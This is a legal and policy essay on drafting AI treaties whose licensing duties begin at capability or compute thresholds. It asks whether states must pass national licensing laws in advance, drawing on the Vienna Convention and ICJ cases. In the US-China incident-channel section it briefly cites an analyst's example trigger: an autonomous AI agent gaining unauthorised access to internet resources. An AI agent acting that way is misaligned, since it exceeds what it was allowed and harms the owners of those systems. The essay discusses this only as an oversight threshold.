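# Drafting AI treaties with capability-threshold triggers and duties to prepare national law in advance

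## What a capability-threshold trigger is and where AI agreements stand

A capability-threshold trigger is a provision in an international agreement that starts a duty only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. A state might then have to license the companies that build such systems, or report on their work to other governments. Researchers have drafted several agreements around thresholds, and since September 2026 more than twenty governments have asked for an institution that could convene states when AI crosses a threshold. No binding AI treaty appears to contain such a trigger yet, so most of the drafting choices are still open.

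The choice that is easiest to overlook concerns national law. Suppose a treaty obliges its members to license any AI model above a certain level of capability. No model reaches that level for some years, and one member, busy with other legislation, doesn't pass a licensing law. Then a company on its territory trains a model that exceeds the level. The responsible minister asks the company for its test results and tells it not to release the model without a licence. The company's lawyers reply that no statute requires it to hand over the results and that no law has created a licence for it to apply for.

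A treaty binds states, and in many legal systems it gives officials no power over a private firm until parliament passes a law. Even where courts apply treaties directly, a clause that obliges states to "require a licence" leaves open which office issues the licence, on what grounds it may refuse and what penalty a company faces for proceeding without one. If the capability threshold is crossed before a state has settled these matters in law, the state may owe a duty it cannot perform, because it has no time left to write the statute and hire people who understand technical evaluations. Its failure to prepare earlier breaches the treaty only if the treaty obliged it to prepare.

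### The parts of a triggered clause

An invented clause shows the parts:

> 1. When the Council determines that an AI system has reached the capability described in Annex A, each Party shall prohibit the further training or release of such systems without a licence.
> 2. Each Party shall adopt the laws needed to carry out paragraph 1 within twelve months of this Agreement's entry into force.

Annex A would state the capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The determination is the Council's formal finding that a system has reached that threshold. In this clause the determination is also the trigger, the event that starts the duty, though drafters could choose another event, such as the crossing itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The licensing duty in paragraph 1 is the triggered duty. Paragraph 2 contains the preparatory duty,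 which applies from the treaty's first day and gives each state the legal means to act later. The clause would still seem complete without paragraph 2, which is one reason a drafter could leave it out.

Some treaty thresholds define the scope of a duty rather than trigger it. A treaty may require its members to regulate every model above a threshold from the first day, so every member immediately needs a national law covering those models. In the sample clause, by contrast, the licensing duty begins when a model crosses the threshold. The two arrangements can seem much the same to a country with no developer near the threshold, because in both cases nobody notices a missing law until a model crosses it.

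A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that binds them under international law. States usually join a large treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which normally signals an intention to join but does not yet bind the state to the main obligations. Later, often after a vote in parliament, the state ratifies the treaty and so formally consents to be bound. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind the states that have ratified it, on a date set in its text or when a condition set there is met, commonly a certain number of ratifications. A trigger adds one more date, which nobody can know in advance, so a treaty could be in force for a decade without its central duty taking effect.

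The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties, and lawyers turn to it when a treaty is unclear or does not address a question. Governments and courts treat many of its rules as binding even on states that never joined it, including the United States. The convention does not cover political declarations. Leaders sign these too, but a declaration does not legally oblige states to carry out its commitments, so it creates no legal duty to prepare national law in advance.

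### Why drafts count computation

Capability is hard to measure, so most proposals use something that regulators can count instead. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform while training a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Compute also depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to detect and withhold than an algorithm. It also suits licensing, because a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting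 it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until at least part of the model exists.

Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, as advocates of using it accept. Scaling laws describe a pattern in past models that may not hold for future ones. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Scholefield and colleagues treat a compute threshold as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The highest threshold in the drafts is ten thousand times the lowest.

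### From company promises to draft treaties

The reasoning behind triggered duties is clearest in writing about what companies should promise. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments". If an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or further development if they are not. Karnofsky called X the tripwire capability. His main example was a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that determined users could not extract the advice and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work.

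Much of the attraction is political. People who expect the tripwire capability soon can support the commitment because they think it will take effect, and people who expect it late or never can support it because they think it will require little beyond some testing. Governments negotiating a treaty face a similar disagreement, and a conditional duty offers them a similar compromise. But sceptical governments have the least reason to pass a licensing law early, and the compromise that brought them into the treaty gives them an excuse to wait.

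Karnofsky addressed preparation. One claimed benefit of if-then commitments was that a company could forecast when its models would reach the tripwire and plan its security work backwards from that date. Anthropic, an AI developer, reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky also recommended a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is plainly present. Both ideas apply well enough to treaties.

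Pausing works less well as a fallback for governments than for companies. A company can stop work on its own model if the model reaches the threshold before the company is prepared. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, provided for putting deployment or development on hold if a model reached the threshold before the protections were ready. A government that has not yet passed the necessary law has no model of its own to pause and lacks the power to order others to pause theirs.

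Governments had meanwhile begun to name capabilities themselves. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and from the European Union agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This is a rough capability threshold, but the ministers attached no legal duty to it.

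Draft treaties with thresholds slightly predate Karnofsky's primer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which later reviewers credit jointly to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed two compute thresholds, to be reviewed at an annual conference. States would regulate developers above the lower "Danger Threshold" and prohibit AI systems above the higher "Moratorium Threshold". The thresholds determine which systems the law must cover, but they do not postpone the duty to have a law, because each state undertakes to regulate and prohibit from the treaty's entry into force.

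Miotti also included something close to a preparatory duty. Under Article IV, each state would develop and regularly test emergency plans for detecting and halting dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the higher threshold. Under Article V, each state would build the infrastructure needed to enforce the treaty. Both provisions are sensible, and the testing requirement is better than much of what later drafters have offered. But neither article sets a deadline or lists the legal powers a state must hold. A government could run a convincing exercise without discovering that its officials had no legal authority to order a halt.

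Scholefield and colleagues then proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. An institute that now does research and voluntary testing would need legal authority to halt a private company's work, and normally only national law can grant that authority.

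Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed proposals with higher thresholds, above which only a joint international laboratory could build systems, or nobody could. A later draft, published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, likewise limits training by compute, within a coalition led by the United States and China.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

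The first existing treaty to check is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. It has no capability or compute threshold. Its parties undertake to adopt or maintain measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI, and they may grade those measures by the severity and probability of harm. That duty does not depend on a technical event. The convention therefore gives drafters a model of a general duty to legislate, but no guidance on how to write a trigger.

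The closest governments have come to endorsing a trigger is a political statement. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time. The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI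 development* (2026).

The leaders did not name a threshold or propose who would determine that a model had crossed one. The Call is not binding, and governments would have to negotiate those details, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The only consequence the signatories proposed for crossing a threshold is a meeting. A state can send a minister without passing new legislation, but if it has no reporting law, the minister might have little to tell the others.

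The launch list named 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries missing from it. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but neither the United States nor China had signed by late October. Some of the leaders met online that month and discussed practical cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, modelled on the one in civil aviation.

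Some critics think the approach is too slow. According to the cash.ch report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He also said the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account under existing law. The delay is hard to dispute, but it is a better argument for creating national powers early than for giving up on a treaty, since a state can pass a reporting law while negotiations continue.

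A newer text has wider support among the large economies but contains no threshold. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the United Kingdom, France and Japan among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to early-warning systems for serious incidents. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which presupposes that each country has such an authority. The declaration is non-binding, and the experts who spoke to Global News for *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* doubted that it would work without regulators to follow it up. The American and Chinese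 governments did not sign.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official accounts, which use different terms. The White House wrote of "SI", for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI". Miotti's draft defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, and under that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would cover far less than one for AI incidents. The mismatch does little harm in a press release, but in a treaty two states could disagree about whether a duty had begun because they had never agreed what it covered.

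The trigger for this channel would be an incident that has already happened, not a level of capability, but the need for domestic law is much the same. Paul Triolo, a China and technology policy consultant, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without a reporting law, a government depends on companies' goodwill for the warnings it would pass on. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These are analysts' expectations,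 and they imply different thresholds. An intrusion that damages nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compared the channel with the nuclear hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents and the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option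 to contain chip row*, reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had not yet published its own account. The reported results include no definition of an incident or threshold for notification. Trump had said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That position makes an early agreement on triggered restrictions unlikely.

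G20 leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The American hosts have narrowed the agenda, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes AI as an innovation theme, alongside deregulation and energy. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to make AI central to the presidency and, as Stanciuc reported, wants to broker a global AI agreement. A negotiation about thresholds therefore seems more likely under the British presidency than in Miami.

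## Deciding whether a silent treaty implies a duty to prepare

Suppose the negotiators of an AI treaty agree on one operative sentence and stop there:

> Each Party shall require a licence for the training of any model exceeding the capability threshold in Annex A.

The sentence doesn't mention legislation and gives no date. A government lawyer could defend three readings of it. On the day-one reading, a state must have a licensing rule in its national law as soon as the treaty binds it. On the just-in-time reading, the state chooses when to legislate, provided the rule is in force before anyone on its territory starts a training run that the sentence covers. On the after-the-fact reading, the state owes nothing until a model has exceeded the threshold, and may start drafting its law then. Only the after-the-fact reading lets a state do nothing in advance, so if that reading is untenable,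 the treaty implies a duty to prepare.

Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the rules for interpreting treaties. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, applies them even to treaties older than the Vienna Convention. In May 2026 it applied them to the International Labour Organization's 1948 convention on freedom of association, which never mentions a right to strike. The organization had asked whether the convention protects that right, and the court advised, by ten votes to four, that it does (International Court of Justice, 2026). Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one is now the obvious starting point for an argument about what a silent treaty implies.

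### Reading the sentence step by step

Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Court treats this as a single operation, though lawyers usually begin with the words.

The wording here favours an early law. A town that requires a permit for bonfires above a certain height has that rule even if nobody has built one that tall. People also obtain a licence before they act, so a government that creates its licence after a company has trained the model has not required one for that training.

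The word "exceeding" is harder to interpret. A reluctant state could argue that "any model exceeding" the threshold must mean a model that already exceeds it, since testers need a model to test. The licence would then cover only further training of that model. The grammar allows this reading, but it would let a developer train the first model to cross the threshold without a licence. The more natural reading covers training that is expected to produce such a model, although the sentence doesn't specify whose expectation counts.

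Context means the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes, and any related agreement that the parties made when they concluded it. Advance licensing makes obvious sense if Annex A sets a compute threshold, but if the annex describes an ability, the state needs some way to predict before training starts whether the model will have it. Another article might give the parties twelve months to pass laws on incident reporting. A reluctant state would then ask why the licensing article has no such deadline.

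The Court usually looks for a treaty's purpose in its preamble and text. A preamble about preventing the uncontrolled development of dangerous models would support a duty to legislate early. A preamble that balanced safety against innovation would support it less, because a state could say that it was waiting for a real danger to appear before burdening industry.

Under Article 31, the parties' later decisions and practice also count. If all of them adopted a decision stating that the sentence requires a law within a year, that would nearly settle the matter. Practice carries similar weight only if it shows that all the parties agree. In the strike case, a significant majority of states had accepted the right, but the International Court of Justice found no agreed practice because a number of others had clearly objected. A few reluctant governments could therefore state their disagreement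 and prevent other states' early licensing laws from establishing what the sentence means. The Court could still consider those laws under Article 32, as weaker evidence.

Other international law that applies between the parties also counts in interpreting the treaty. The strike opinion relied on two human rights covenants of 1966, and all but eight parties to the labour convention had joined one and all but seven had joined the other. No AI agreement has such wide membership. The Council of Europe's AI convention contains a general duty to legislate, but it would be poor evidence of what a much larger group of states meant by "require a licence".

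Article 31 also gives a term a special meaning where the parties intended one. Negotiators could show that intention most simply in a definitions article, by stating that "require a licence" means keeping a licensing law in force. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on AI agents designed to obey treaty texts, considers a larger step, in which states write special interpretation rules into the treaty and create their own body to apply them.

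Article 32 lets an interpreter use drafting history to confirm a meaning, or to determine one when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A deletion would weaken the case for an implied duty the most. If an early draft gave each Party twelve months to legislate and the negotiators deleted that provision, a reluctant state would argue that they had rejected the duty. The International Court of Justice drew a similar inference in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a judgment on Costa Rica's use of a river belonging to Nicaragua. The two countries had used one Spanish phrase in an unratified treaty of 1857 and a different one in the treaty that replaced it in 1858, and the Court concluded that they had meant something different. But negotiators also delete provisions because they consider them obvious or cannot agree on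 a deadline, so it would help to record the reason in the minutes.

The last check is to compare the treaty's language versions, which delegations should do but seldom do for this purpose. States usually conclude UN treaties in six languages, and under Article 33 each version has equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If a difference remains after they have applied Articles 31 and 32, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. A French translator might well render "any model exceeding" as *tout modèle qui dépasserait*, "any model that would exceed", which clearly covers models that nobody has trained yet. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the Chinese version might not distinguish "exceeds" from "will exceed". Since the English participle can also have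 the wider French meaning, reconciling the three versions would probably favour licensing before training.

### The case for an implied duty

Under the after-the-fact reading, the licence is not in place when it is most needed. Lawyers answer such readings with the principle of effectiveness, under which an interpreter choosing between two possible meanings of a provision should avoid the one that deprives it of effect.

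The leading example is a border dispute between Libya and Chad. In a 1955 treaty, Libya and France, which then governed Chad, recognised the frontiers resulting from older agreements listed in an annex. Libya later argued that the treaty confirmed only existing frontiers and left the southern one undefined. In 1994 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument, because some of the listed agreements would then have had no function and the parties had clearly wanted a complete settlement. The Court called effectiveness one of the fundamental principles of treaty interpretation.

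The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Libya's reading made part of the annex pointless, whereas the after-the-fact reading leaves the licensing sentence some effect. Later models would need licences once the state had passed its law, though the first model would not. That might be tolerable for an ordinary product, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model without permission fails in its main purpose if the first one goes unlicensed. The effectiveness argument here therefore depends heavily on how clearly the negotiators stated that purpose.

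The river case gives more direct support, because the International Court of Justice inferred a right and a duty that the 1858 treaty did not state. The treaty gave Costa Rica a right to navigate "for the purposes of commerce". The Court held that people living on the Costa Rican bank could also use the river for everyday needs, such as getting to school or a doctor, because the parties could not have meant to cut them off when they drew the border along that bank. It also held that Nicaragua had to notify Costa Rica of its navigation rules, although the treaty contained no general duty to do so. It based this duty on the combination of a 1956 agreement to cooperate on river traffic, the practical needs of a river in which both states had rights, and the fact that boat operators can follow only rules they know about.

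Licensing has similar practical needs, since neither companies nor officials can use a licence that no law has created. But the Court found only a duty to notify Costa Rica of the rules, with no duty to consult or even warn it before adopting them. A tribunal following this approach would probably infer that a state needs a legal basis for its licence in time for the first covered training run. It would be much less likely to infer a duty to hire evaluators, build a test laboratory or require companies to report their plans, even if those steps would be useful.

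### The case against

Some earlier treaties include preparatory duties, with deadlines or a requirement to name a national office, so states know how to write them. If negotiators left such a duty out, perhaps they did not want one. The best authority for this argument is the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950).

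Those peace treaties sent disputes to three-member commissions. Each side appointed one member, and the two sides chose the third together. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, accused of suppressing human rights, refused to appoint anyone. The UN General Assembly asked whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, which would have produced a commission of two. The Court answered no, by eleven votes to two. It held that the Secretary-General's power covered a failure to agree on the third member, not a refusal to take part. The Court found that the three governments had broken their obligations, but said its task was to "interpret the Treaties, not to revise them", and that the aim of making the treaties effective could not justify reading them against their letter and spirit. It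 added that a few other treaties expressly provided for such a refusal, which suggested that their drafters did not think interpretation could fill the gap.

A reluctant state would use that last remark against an implied duty to prepare, but the two situations differ. In 1950 the Court would have had to give an official a power that the treaties granted only in other circumstances, and so create a body they did not provide for. A court could conclude that a state must be able to issue the licence it has promised to require without creating any new power or institution. The 1950 opinion would be a serious obstacle to a bolder claim, such as that the treaty's council could itself issue licences in a country without a licensing law.

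The inference from silence has also weakened somewhat. In the strike opinion, the International Court of Justice held that silence excludes a matter from a treaty only when the text, context, object and purpose support excluding it. The 1858 river treaty expressly required the two countries to agree on certain taxes and consult on canal projects, yet the Court inferred a further duty to notify. Negotiators may write a preparatory clause to set a deadline, without believing that states would otherwise be free to do nothing.

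The strike opinion gives this argument limited support. The labour convention protects the "activities" of workers' organisations, a word that easily covers strikes. The licensing sentence has no comparably broad term, so the argument depends mostly on "require". The judges were also divided. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, Judge Peter Tomka thought the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the result human rights advocacy rather than interpretation. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, supported the outcome but wanted reasoning that took better account of state consent. Judges with those concerns would hesitate to find a duty to legislate that no parliament had noticed when it approved the treaty.

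Governments sometimes go further and argue that any limit on their sovereignty should be read narrowly. The Court rejected that argument in the river case. It said that nobody should presume such limits, but that a clause that imposes one should be read like any other.

A better objection is that a separate duty to prepare may be unnecessary. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its national law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. If a company starts a covered training run and the state has no licensing law, the state is responsible for that failure whether or not it had an earlier duty to prepare. This is a good argument for the just-in-time reading, under which a state legislates when it likes and bears the risk of being late, but not for the after-the-fact reading. The drawback of the just-in-time reading is that the other parties could see that a state was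 unprepared but might have no legal complaint until the run began.

### When the meaning of a term changes

The argument so far depends on the assumption that everyone knows which models the sentence covers. But a treaty may last for decades, and engineers may come to use words such as "capability" differently.

In the river case, Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, so Costa Rica had no treaty right to carry tourists. The International Court of Justice applied the present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for a fare, because of what the parties originally intended. The Court presumes that parties meant a generic term to evolve if they knew its meaning was likely to change and used it in a treaty of very long or indefinite duration.

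"Frontier model" would fit that description almost perfectly, because anyone who puts the phrase in a treaty knows that the models at the frontier will change. If the negotiators had written "any frontier model" in the licensing sentence, a tribunal in 2040 would very probably apply it to the models at the frontier in 2040. "Capability" is also generic. A tribunal might accept that it includes what a model can do with tools built after the treaty was signed, unless Annex A described the test conditions.

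Other terms keep their original meaning. The Court gave "dispute" in an 1836 treaty the meaning it had in Morocco at the time, and did the same for "centre of the main channel" in an Anglo-German agreement of 1890. The second example is closer to a technical annex. If Annex A sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or at a particular score on a named version of a test, that figure will stay the same unless the parties amend it, even if engineers' ideas about danger change. A tribunal would also be more likely to fix the meaning at signature if the treaty lasted only a few years, if it defined a term by reference to a date, or if the drafting history showed that the parties had bargained over a closed list of models.

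Preparation is harder when the meaning of a treaty term changes over time. A state could pass a licensing law on time, copy into it the current understanding of "frontier model", and find ten years later that the law no longer covers the same models as the treaty. Reluctant states can therefore fairly say that they cannot write a final law for a changing class of models, but if their constitution permits, they can write one that refers to the treaty's definition and lets a minister update the details.

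### Between signature and entry into force

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty that is not yet in force, provided its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

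Article 18 is therefore little help in arguing for early legislation, because it forbids certain acts, and a parliament that has not yet passed a licensing law has not acted. The case for a breach would be stronger if a signatory gave its largest AI company a binding twenty-year exemption from any future licensing requirement, because the state could then hardly perform the treaty after joining it. A tax break for data centres would almost certainly not breach the article, even if it brought the threshold closer. Most cases will fall between these two, and lawyers disagree about how much an act must damage the treaty to count as a breach.

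### Three small changes to the sentence

The likely reading shifts a good deal with a few words. The first version names the law itself:

> Each Party shall **have in force a law requiring** a licence to train any model that exceeds the capability threshold in Annex A.

This makes the day-one reading close to certain. The state must have the law in place when the treaty starts to bind it, even if no company on its territory is near the threshold.

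The second version adds a starting event:

> **Once a model exceeds the capability threshold in Annex A,** each Party shall require a licence for the training of **such models**.

Under this version, the after-the-fact reading is defensible. The licensing duty begins only when a model crosses the threshold, and the wording deliberately exempts that first model. A state that wants its partners to prepare can still argue that the sentence provides no grace period, so the licence must be available as soon as the duty begins. That argument from effectiveness is reasonable, but the wording no longer supports it. A strict capability-threshold trigger resembles this version, which leaves the duty to prepare most open to doubt.

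A diplomat might propose the third version late at night to win over a hesitant government:

> Each Party shall**, subject to its national law,** require a licence for the training of any model exceeding the capability threshold in Annex A.

A state without a licensing law could reply that its national law does not allow it to require a licence. Article 27 would be a weak answer, because the treaty itself would make the duty depend on national law. A tribunal might still require some good-faith effort, but it would struggle to derive a duty to legislate from these words.

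### The stronger reading of the original sentence

Without any of these changes, the sentence most likely obliges a state to have a legal basis for its licence before the first covered training run begins. A lawyer can be fairly confident of this much, because "require", "licence" and the treaty's probable purpose all support that reading, and the 1950 opinion does not rule it out. The after-the-fact reading is clearly the weakest of the three.

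The choice between the day-one and just-in-time readings is much closer. The day-one reading seems slightly better, since "require" suggests a standing rule and a government without reporting powers may not learn of a training run until it has begun. But a careful tribunal could prefer the just-in-time reading without obvious error. No court has yet interpreted a capability threshold, and many AI treaties may give no court the power to do so, in which case each government will start from the reading its own lawyers prefer. Confidence should be low that a silent treaty requires anything beyond the bare legal basis, such as staffing a licensing office or collecting reports from companies in advance.

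## Deciding when a failure to prepare breaks international law

Suppose a treaty with the licensing sentence takes effect in January 2028. In June 2031 a company starts the first training run that the sentence covers, in a country that has never passed a licensing law. Nearly every lawyer would agree that the country is in breach at that point. They would disagree about whether it was already in breach in 2029, when it had no law but nobody needed a licence. This matters because in 2029 the other members still had time to press for a law.

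Whether a duty is in force, whether it has fallen due and whether the state has broken it are separate questions. Someone who takes out a loan in January is bound by it at once but cannot default before the first repayment date. Under the earlier sample clause, a state without a law in the thirteenth month has broken its preparatory duty, even if the Council never makes a determination and the licensing duty never falls due. The bare licensing sentence has no date, so lawyers have to work out from general law when the duty it creates falls due.

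Much of that law is in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001 and published with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 13, a state can breach only a duty that binds it at the time. A country that joins the AI treaty in 2030 therefore did not breach it by having no law in 2029. A tribunal could still consider earlier facts, such as warnings its ministry had received.

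### Duties of conduct and duties of result

A duty of result obliges a state to achieve something, while a duty of conduct obliges it to try. Due diligence is the usual measure of whether it tried hard enough. "Have a licensing law in force" is a duty of result. A government that introduces a bill and loses the vote has still not fulfilled it, because the legislature is an organ of the state. "Take all reasonable measures to stop unlicensed training" is a duty of conduct. A state with a sound law and competent inspectors fulfills it even if one company evades them.

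The distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result decides fewer cases than its prominence suggests. The International Law Commission gave the example of *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), in which an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he had not known about. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as a duty of result, yet it still examined what more Italy could have done. A tribunal might likewise examine what more a state could have done if its licensing law turned out to have a gap, but it would have less reason to do so if the state had passed no law at all.

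### Authorities that favour early preparation

The oldest is *Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* (1925), an advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. Greece and Turkey had agreed in 1923 on a compulsory exchange of populations that exempted Greeks already "established" in Constantinople. Turkey wanted its own law to determine who was established, but the judges held that the word described a situation of fact, which Turkish law did not control. The agreement also obliged both countries to make any legal changes it required. The judges remarked that this clause only stressed the self-evident principle that a state with valid international obligations must change its law as far as necessary to fulfil them.

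This strongly supports a duty to legislate even when a treaty doesn't mention one, because the judges thought the duty would exist without the clause. It gives much weaker support on timing, because the exchange was already under way and the judges had no reason to consider whether a state must change its law before anyone needs the change.

*Belgium v. Senegal*, which the International Court of Justice (2012) decided under the UN Convention against Torture, is the closest precedent for a state's failure to pass a required AI law. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, or extradite him to Belgium. The convention placed three duties on Senegal. It had to legislate to give its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad, for cases in which the suspect was on its territory. Once a suspect was there, it had to make a preliminary inquiry immediately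 and, unless it extradited the suspect, submit the case to its prosecutors. The Court described the inquiry and prosecution duties as triggered by the suspect's presence. The duty to legislate had no such trigger, so the convention resembled a treaty with one preparatory duty and two triggered duties.

The convention bound Senegal from June 1987, but Senegal did not pass the necessary law until 2007. In 2000, complainants in Dakar accused Habré of torture, and the appeal court there stopped the case because no statute gave Senegalese courts jurisdiction. Senegal's highest court agreed in 2001.

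Senegal passed its jurisdiction law before Belgium sued in 2009, which ended the dispute on that point, so the International Court of Justice could not rule on whether the delay was itself a breach. The Court could still consider how the delay had affected Senegal's duties to hold an inquiry and to prosecute. It called the law a necessary condition for both, and said its absence had "necessarily affected" Senegal's performance of them. It also said that a state must legislate as soon as the convention binds it, because the duty is partly preventive and states deter torturers by preparing in advance to prosecute them.

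The Court then held that Senegal had to begin an inquiry as soon as it had reason to suspect Habré, which was at the latest when the first complaint arrived in 2000. The treaty set no deadline for prosecution, but the Court read it as implicitly requiring action within a reasonable time. Senegal should therefore have taken all necessary measures as soon as possible, particularly after the 2000 complaint. Its courts' rulings and its lack of a statute could not excuse the delay, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention excludes national law as a justification. The Court also rejected lack of money and Senegal's referral of the matter to the African Union as excuses. Senegal remained in breach after passing the law because it still opened no inquiry after a further complaint in 2008. The Court found both breaches by fourteen votes to two.

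The Court's statement that a state must legislate as soon as a treaty binds it may not carry over to the licensing sentence, because it concerned an express duty to legislate, which that sentence lacks. The Court also had no jurisdiction over that duty in the case. A drafter can rely more safely on the finding about the triggered duties. A missing law did not postpone them, and Senegal was in breach from 2000, even though performance was then legally impossible in its own courts. Article 27 has the same limit as that finding. It stops a state from using its national law as an excuse once a duty has fallen due, but it does not make the duty fall due any earlier.

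Senegal's delay also put its power to try Habré in doubt. In 2010 a West African regional court considered that the 2007 law might violate the rule against retroactive criminal laws, and that only a special international court should try him. The International Court of Justice held that this ruling could not affect Senegal's duty. A government that passes its AI licensing law after the first covered training run could likewise remain answerable to its treaty partners but be unable to punish the company for training without a licence that did not yet exist.

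Early preparation is also easier to demand when a treaty sets out the law that states must enact. The International Law Commission noted that lawyers generally read treaties that lay down a uniform law as requiring states to enact it immediately. They would probably read an AI treaty the same way if it annexed a model licensing statute that each member undertook to adopt.

### What due diligence requires in advance

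Four later decisions and opinions support a duty to regulate before harm occurs, though each concerns the environment. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the countries share. The International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them, including by monitoring private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify before authorising the mills, but Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. A state can therefore breach a duty that applies before an activity begins, even if no harm follows.

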